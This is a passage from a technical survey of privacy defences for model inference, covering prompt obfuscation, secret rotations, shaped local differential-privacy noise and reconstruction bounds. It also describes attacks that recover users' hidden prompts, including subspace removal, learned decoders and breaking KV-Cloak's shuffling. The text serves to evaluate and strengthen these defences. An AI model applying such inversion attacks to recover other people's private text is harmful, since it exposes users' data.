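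In the real transform, the final matrix has 1,024 rows, so every displacement lies in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions, however long the transform is trained. In practice, the attacker needed only 64 of them. Removing 64 of the embedding's 5,120 dimensions loses very little, because an embedding spread evenly over all of them would keep 98.75% of its squared length. Changing the strength $a$ doesn't help the client, since it only rescales the displacement within the same subspace. A covariance argument predicted the same weakness for images with noise in a fixed null space, but here the attacker learned the subspace from chosen inputs.

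Keeping the transform secret didn't help either. Roopa and Roopa estimated the subspace from one trained copy and attacked prompts disguised by another. This recovered every content token in all 42 pairs they tried. The likely reason is that the final matrix starts at zero in every run, so the training gradients determine its directions, and these gradients pass through the same frozen model. Different runs therefore tend to find the same directions that the model tolerates. (Several of the copies described in the paper share a random seed or a parent, so the overlap might be smaller between fully independent runs.)

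The attacker needs a related transform and the ability to run it on chosen text. This requirement is easy to meet if the provider distributes the transform to its customers. Someone who only observes ordinary traffic has a harder task. Roopa and Roopa expect that such an attacker could treat the many tokens that still decode correctly as known pairs, but they haven't shown this, and an early attempt on a smaller model recovered nothing.

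They also did not test some possible fixes. Adding random noise in all 5,120 dimensions would prevent exact removal, and a transform without the narrow bottleneck might spread its displacements more widely. Either change could reduce accuracy further.

The training logs, the answers to individual questions and the attack results are not public, so nobody outside the project can check the figures. The claim about the subspace is the easiest to trust, because the limit of 1,024 dimensions follows from the architecture, and Cao and colleagues had already recovered every token from their own keyless version.

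### When a failed attack means little

A high hiding rate means only that one simple decoder failed. Applying the same rotation to every embedding would make that decoder fail almost completely but preserve all the distances between tokens. A low rate is more informative, because it shows that even a simple attack works.

A learned decoder can recover disguised text even when nearest-neighbour search fails. Huang, Hong and Wei (2026), in *DeepInvert*, attacked nine defences for text, including ObfusLM, which permutes the vocabulary and mixes the embeddings of several tokens. In one example, the original embedding of "audience" wasn't among the five nearest to the disguised one. However, the disguise largely preserved the relative distances between tokens, because the language model depends on them. They trained a decoder on text they had disguised themselves with imitations of ObfusLM, then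 improved it using real disguised vectors whose text they didn't know. The decoder recovered 73.5% of tokens, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. Some defences that add differential-privacy noise did resist the attack on simple tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence.

A convincing test of a prompt disguise would therefore give the attacker the transform, let them run it on text of their choice, and include both a subspace attack and a learned decoder. If the scheme uses a key, the attacker should also see many prompts disguised with the same key.

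### Secret rotations

Another family of defences needs no ignored directions at all. If $Q$ is a secret rotation, the client can send $Qh$ and have the host use the matrix $WQ^\top$ in place of $W$. The result is exact, because

$$(WQ^\top)(Qh)=Wh .$$

*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole transformer by slightly changing how the layers normalise their inputs, then rotating the weights of every layer to match. The method relies on symmetry, so it works even if the model responds strongly to every direction. However, the host must run weights that the client has rotated instead of its usual copy of the model, and the client keeps the embedding table and the last step of the computation.

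A rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the distances between them. Most tokens have embeddings of distinct lengths, so an attacker who compares lengths with the public table can recover nearly 100% of the tokens. Yukhimchuk and colleagues prevent this by privately fine-tuning the table. After fine-tuning, the strongest attack they tried ranked the right token in its top ten at most 1.3% of the time, compared with over 35% for a nearest-neighbour attack on the model without rotation. Some of this protection comes from the fine-tuning, for which they chose a high learning rate partly to weaken the attacks.

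Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, also transform the weights and the prompt together, using a secret permutation of the vocabulary, invertible matrices and noise. The answer comes back permuted, so the method hides it too. On a model with 671 billion parameters, accuracy fell by at most 3.5%, and the attacks they tested recovered fewer than 5% of tokens.

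These schemes need adaptive tests too. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on KV-Cloak, which protects the vectors that a model stores to avoid reprocessing earlier text. KV-Cloak applies secret rotations that it reuses, then shuffles the rows of each block afresh. The attackers submitted a prompt that repeated a single token, which made all the rows identical before KV-Cloak added a marker to one of them. Shuffling could then change only the marker's position, so a block of 16 rows had 16 distinguishable states instead of about 21 trillion. By comparing these states, the attackers worked out how to undo the secret transformations, and they recovered every token in other users' blocks, though not the order of the tokens within a block. Regularly replacing the row-level secrets stopped them from applying what they had learned to later requests.

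## Shaping differential-privacy noise to a model's sensitivity

Many of the disguises described so far fail against someone who learns which directions carry the noise. Differential privacy assumes that the attacker knows the whole procedure, including the model's weights and the strength of the noise, and lacks only the random numbers drawn for a particular record. This protection reduces accuracy, but using the model's sensitivity spectrum can help limit the loss.

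### The guarantee and its price

In local differential privacy, each person randomises their own record before sending it, so they don't have to trust the recipient. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $\varepsilon$-local differential privacy if, for any two possible records $z$ and $z'$ and any set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(z)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(z')\in S].$$

Whatever the recipient sees is therefore at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely under one record as under any other. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy.

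The Laplace mechanism achieves this by adding independent noise to each coordinate, with density proportional to $e^{-|u|/b}$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,b$. The scale is $b=\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible $\ell_1$ distance between two records (the sum of the absolute differences in their coordinates). Replacing $z$ with $z'$ changes the density of any output by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/b}=e^\varepsilon$, as required.

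The guarantee also holds after post-processing, so no computation on the released record can weaken it unless the computation uses more private data. This is because each set of final results corresponds to some set of released records, and the inequality holds for every such set.

If every direction gets equal noise, the noise quickly becomes much larger than the data as the number of coordinates grows. If a record has 64 numbers between 0 and 1, then $\Delta=64$. With $\varepsilon=1$, each number receives noise with a standard deviation of about 90, although it can vary by at most 1. Doubling the number of coordinates doubles the noise on each one, even if the new ones don't affect the model's output.

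### Rotate, rescale, clip, add noise, undo

Ha and colleagues reduce the noise in the directions to which a public model is sensitive, and allow more in the others:

1. Compute the model's Jacobians on public data, average $J^\top J$ over the inputs, and find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues $\gamma_i$ of the average.
2. Choose a noise multiplier $s_i$ for each eigenvector, with smaller multipliers for larger eigenvalues.
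3. Subtract a fixed public offset from the private record, express the result in the eigenvector coordinates, and divide coordinate $i$ by $s_i$.
4. If the absolute values of the coordinates add up to more than a threshold $\rho$, shrink the whole vector until they add up to $\rho$. This is the clipping step.
5. Add Laplace noise of scale $2\rho/\varepsilon$ to every coordinate.
6. Multiply coordinate $i$ by $s_i$, rotate back and restore the offset.

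Apart from any distortion from clipping, the result is the original record plus noise that is $s_i$ times as strong along eigenvector $i$.

The transform uses only public information, so it is the same for every private record. After clipping, any two vectors are at most $2\rho$ apart, so the noise in step 5 is enough for $\varepsilon$-local differential privacy. Step 6 is post-processing, which cannot weaken the guarantee. A recipient can project out the heavy noise in the ignored directions, as attackers did with the masks in earlier sections, but this is also post-processing.

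The proof fails if someone tunes the eigenvectors or the threshold on the private records. The noise also doesn't protect a photograph from a server that receives the original, so the person's own device has to extract the features and add the noise.

Clipping lets the smaller multipliers reduce noise for records of any shape. Suppose that all the records vary along one sensitive direction with a multiplier of 0.75. Step 3 stretches their range by a third, so without clipping the noise would also have to grow by a third, and step 6 would only return it to its original strength. Clipping limits the range but distorts the longest records. In the main experiments, Ha and colleagues set $\rho$ at the 90th percentile of the public training data. On CIFAR-10 images, tighter clipping gave higher accuracy, which suggests that noise did more harm than distortion.

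### How much noise each direction should get

To first order, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ before rescaling causes an expected squared output error of

$$\sigma^2\sum_i\gamma_i s_i^2 .$$

Making every $s_i$ tiny would stretch the records so much that clipping would destroy them, even though it would seem to remove this error. Ha and colleagues therefore require $\sum_i 1/s_i=m$, where $m$ is the number of coordinates. If the records fill a box with equal sides along the eigenvectors, Step 3 divides side $i$ by $s_i$, so the constraint keeps the sum of the sides, and hence $\Delta$, unchanged.

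Writing $t_i=1/s_i$, we have to minimise $\sum_i\gamma_i/t_i^2$ subject to $\sum_i t_i=m$. At the minimum, the derivative $-2\gamma_i/t_i^3$ must be the same for every $i$, since otherwise shifting some of the total from one $t_i$ to another would reduce the error. So $t_i$ is proportional to $\gamma_i^{1/3}$, and

$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j\gamma_j^{1/3}}{m\,\gamma_i^{1/3}} .$$

The noise scale is proportional to the eigenvalue to the power $-1/3$. For eigenvalues of 8 and 1, the cube roots are 2 and 1, which gives multipliers of $3/4=0.75$ and $3/2=1.5$. With $\sigma=1$, equal noise causes an error of $8+1=9$, while the shaped noise causes $8\times0.75^2+1\times1.5^2=6.75$, a quarter less.

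The possible improvement depends on how unequal the eigenvalues are. There is none if they are all equal, and the error falls by a factor of up to $m^2$ if only one is nonzero. The formula would then give infinite noise to the directions with zero eigenvalues, so Ha and colleagues cap each $s_i$ at about 32 and divide the rest of the total among the other directions.

The rule is optimal only for this first-order error. It does not account for the distortion from clipping, and for a ReLU network the formula is exact only if the record stays in the same linear region after the noise is added.

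### Forecasting household electricity use

The first experiment used electricity records from 5,547 London households. Ha and colleagues trained a linear model on the first 14 months of data from 3,000 households to predict a day's average consumption from the previous 16 days. They tested it on later data from the other households. The server combined the randomised records of a group of households before making each forecast, so the errors are for groups, not single homes.

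At $\varepsilon=0.5$, shaping the Laplace noise reduced the root mean squared error from 17.63 to 1.05 kilowatt-hours per half-hour, compared with 0.07 without any noise. The error fell by a factor of 16.8, which is close to the largest improvement the rule allows. The forecast is a single number, so only one of the 16 eigenvalues is nonzero, and with the cap the noise along that direction should fall by a factor of 15.5.

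An error of 1.05 is still too large to be useful. In the same test, the earlier method in *Task-aware Privacy Preservation for Multi-dimensional Data* (Cheng, Tang and Chinchali, 2021) had an error of 0.192 at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 0.180 at $\varepsilon=10$. Its error barely changes with $\varepsilon$, as we would expect if its decoder mostly ignores the noisy record and returns the average one. If so, the shaped Laplace noise did worse than a near-constant forecast until $\varepsilon$ reached 4, where its error fell to 0.187. Ha and colleagues could also pull their noisy records towards the public average without weakening privacy, because that is post-processing.

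### Classifying over-bright photographs

The second experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs whose brightness had been altered at the most severe of five levels. A public network turned each photograph into 64 numbers, the mechanism randomised them, and a small ReLU network classified the result. PrivUnit2 is an alternative to the Laplace mechanism that releases a random unit vector biased towards the record's direction. It uses only that direction, which clipping doesn't change, so the clipping threshold sets only the length of the reconstructed vector.

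The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row is a calculation, not an experimental result.

| What the device sends | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 7.5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, Laplace | 10.0 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| Features, shaped Laplace | 10.5 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 19.9 | 24.2 |
| Features, PrivUnit2 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 22.3 | 29.3 | 36.2 |
| Features, shaped PrivUnit2 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 37.5 | 49.8 | 58.4 |
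| Randomised label | 14.5 | 20.8 | 79.0 | 83.2 | 83.6 |

Accuracy without noise was 83.7%, and guessing would give 10%. Shaping raised PrivUnit2's accuracy by 20 points at $\varepsilon=7.5$ but by only 2 points at $\varepsilon=1$.

An $\varepsilon$ of 7.5 gives very weak privacy, because it allows an output to be $e^{7.5}\approx1{,}808$ times as likely under one record as under another. If a recipient initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certain record is yours, one release could raise that to 64%. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, it could raise it to at most 0.16%. The $\varepsilon$ values of repeated releases also add up. This experiment protects each photograph separately, so someone who sends two has a combined $\varepsilon$ of 15. In the electricity experiment, each household contributed only once.

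In the last row, the device also runs the classifier and sends only a randomised label. It reports the network's predicted class with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+9)$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine classes at random. This satisfies the same guarantee and is much more accurate at every $\varepsilon$. The device can do this because the classifier is public and the device already runs the feature extractor. Sending features therefore makes sense only if the recipient needs more than this label, for example to average many people's vectors or to use them in a model that the device can't run.

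No method can give accurate individual answers under a strict privacy budget. With ten equally common classes, accuracy can't exceed $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+9)$, which is 23% at $\varepsilon=1$.

### What the choice of axes contributes

When Ha and colleagues replaced the Jacobian's eigenvectors with random axes or principal components, accuracy fell to 10–11% even at $\varepsilon=10$, much lower than with unshaped PrivUnit2. The variants kept the noise multipliers computed for the Jacobian's axes, so they added very strong noise to directions that the classifier uses. The test shows how much misaligned axes can reduce accuracy, but not how well principal components would work with multipliers computed for them.

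Shaping the noise improved accuracy for all 20 combinations of four image corruptions and five severity levels, even though the Jacobians came from clean photographs. The axes are therefore fairly robust to differences between public and private data.

The models were unusually favourable to the method. The photograph classifier's first layer reduces 64 numbers to ten, so changing the input along at least 54 independent directions never affects its output. A model whose gains decline gradually would benefit less, as in the example with eigenvalues of 8 and 1.

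### Training an encoder for the task

Cheng and colleagues compress a record with an encoder, add Laplace noise to the compressed version, and reconstruct the record with a decoder. In their example, each record has two attributes, age and wage, and the recipient only wants to estimate the average wage. Leaving out age halves the scale of the noise needed for the wage, from 20 to 10.

For linear tasks, they derive the best encoder directly. They first rescale the data to have equal variance in every direction, then find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that measure each direction's importance to the task. If the rescaled data fill a ball and $\varepsilon$ is large, the noise relative to the signal is proportional to $\lambda_i^{-1/4}$. The exponent differs from the $-1/3$ in the other rule because the data are assumed to fill a ball, which limits the sum of the squared coordinates, rather than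 to satisfy a box-like constraint, which treats each coordinate separately.

At small $\varepsilon$, their encoder drops the less important directions completely. For example, suppose the rescaled data lie on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$ and the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. Below $\varepsilon=4$, the best encoder sends only the first direction, because including the second would add more noise than useful information.

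For neural networks, Cheng and colleagues train the encoder and decoder by gradient descent on unprotected records, perhaps from volunteers. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the people who supplied those records, but it does cover everyone who uses the finished encoder, even against an attacker who knows how it works. However, the training algorithm estimates $\Delta$ from sampled records, so a new record outside their range could break the guarantee unless the device clips the encoder's output.

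Their largest reported improvement, a 70% lower loss in breast cancer detection, came at $\varepsilon=100$, where the privacy guarantee is meaningless in practice. On handwritten digits at $\varepsilon=7.5$, Ha and colleagues measured 28.6% accuracy for the trained encoder and 28.5% for their own shaped Laplace noise. Shaped PrivUnit2 reached 72.5%, compared with 43.6% without shaping. Much of shaped PrivUnit2's advantage over the trained encoder therefore came from replacing the Laplace mechanism.

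### Learning which pixels to remove

Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Features Are Equal*, introduced Cloak, which learns how much noise each pixel can take:

1. Give every pixel its own noise level, starting near zero.
2. Adjust the levels by gradient descent, rewarding more noise and penalising classification errors.
3. Replace pixels whose noise level ends up above a threshold with constants, chosen to keep the classifier accurate.

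The owner doesn't need access to the classifier's weights. In one experiment, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained a substitute model for the same task and found that the resulting images worked about as well with the real classifier.

Cloak reduced the estimated mutual information between original and released images by 85%, with a 1.4% loss in accuracy. Its theory limits the average information released but gives no differential-privacy guarantee for any individual image. An attacker may also be able to infer a removed pixel from its neighbours, as with masked images.

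Mireshghallah and colleagues tested against adversaries whether released images could support smile detection while hiding hair colour and glasses. With 95.6% of the features removed, ordinary classifiers did no better than guessing at both hidden attributes, and smile detection fell by about five percentage points. To stop adversaries who retrained on the altered images, they had to remove 98.3% of the features, and this lowered smile detection from 91.8% to 78.9%.

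Cloak also works with individual pixels, so it misses directions that combine several pixels and have no effect on the model's output. If the output depends only on $x_1-x_2$, Cloak would treat both pixels as important, even though changing both by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

### Protecting only nearby inputs

Local differential privacy requires a photograph of a dog to be nearly indistinguishable from one of a cat, even when the user wants to know which animal it shows. Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2023) weaken this requirement in *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release*. Their privacy guarantee applies only to inputs within a chosen distance $R$ of each other, with a small failure probability $\delta$.

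The noise then has to mask only local differences, so its scale depends on the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the encoder stretches the distance between any two inputs in a neighbourhood. If this constant is 0.1 and $R=2$, inputs within $R$ of each other have encodings at most 0.2 apart.

The procedure first proposes a limit for this constant. It then finds the largest neighbourhood of the user's input where the limit holds, and halves that neighbourhood's radius to allow for neighbouring inputs. Next it adds noise to the halved radius, because whether the radius is large enough could reveal something about the input. If the noisy radius is too small, the device sends nothing. Otherwise, it adds Laplace noise to the encoding in proportion to the proposed limit.

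The guarantee makes similar inputs hard to tell apart, even for an attacker who knows the encoder and the whole procedure, but the attacker may still learn the general kind of input. Singh and colleagues usually measure distance in a learned embedding, so the protection in practice depends on which inputs that embedding places close together. Their $\varepsilon$ is therefore not comparable with an $\varepsilon$ from ordinary local differential privacy.

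### Limits on how well anyone can reconstruct the input

Another approach limits the accuracy of reconstruction directly. In *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023), Maeng and colleagues derived a minimum average error for any attacker who sees an encoding. If the encoder adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to its output, its Fisher information about the input is $I=J^\top J/\sigma^2$. Let $d$ be the number of input coordinates and let $S$ measure how tightly the data distribution constrains each direction. (For Gaussian data, $S$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix.) The mean squared error per coordinate is then at least

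$$\frac{d}{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr}I]+\operatorname{tr}S},$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

This adds up the squared gains before dividing, so a single large gain can hide the fact that the encoder discards everything else. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, replaced it with

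$$\frac1d\operatorname{tr}\left(\left(\mathbb{E}[I]+S\right)^{-1}\right),$$

which treats each direction separately. The table applies both bounds to the linear map with gains 3, 0.1 and 0, for independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1. An attacker who saw nothing would have an error of 1.

| Noise in the encoding, σ | Earlier bound | Spectrum-aware bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
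| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

In this example, the newer bound equals the error of the best possible attacker. Without noise, the attacker recovers the first two coordinates perfectly and can only guess the third, so the average error is one third. In general, the bound without noise is zero unless the encoder ignores some direction at practically every input.

The newer bound also accounts for what an attacker can infer from the rest of the data. When a hidden coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 with a visible one, the bound gives a minimum error of 0.19 for the hidden coordinate, which matches the earlier calculation for masked images.

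Both bounds hold against an attacker who knows the encoder and the data distribution, but they apply only to the average error. Some people's records could still be easy to reconstruct, and an image with a large squared error may still show a recognisable face. Hwang and colleagues partly address the second problem by extending their bound to measures of visual similarity such as LPIPS. In practice, they have to estimate $S$ with a generative model and add noise to each image, which slightly blurs the data distribution, so the numerical guarantee for real photographs is only as reliable as that estimate.
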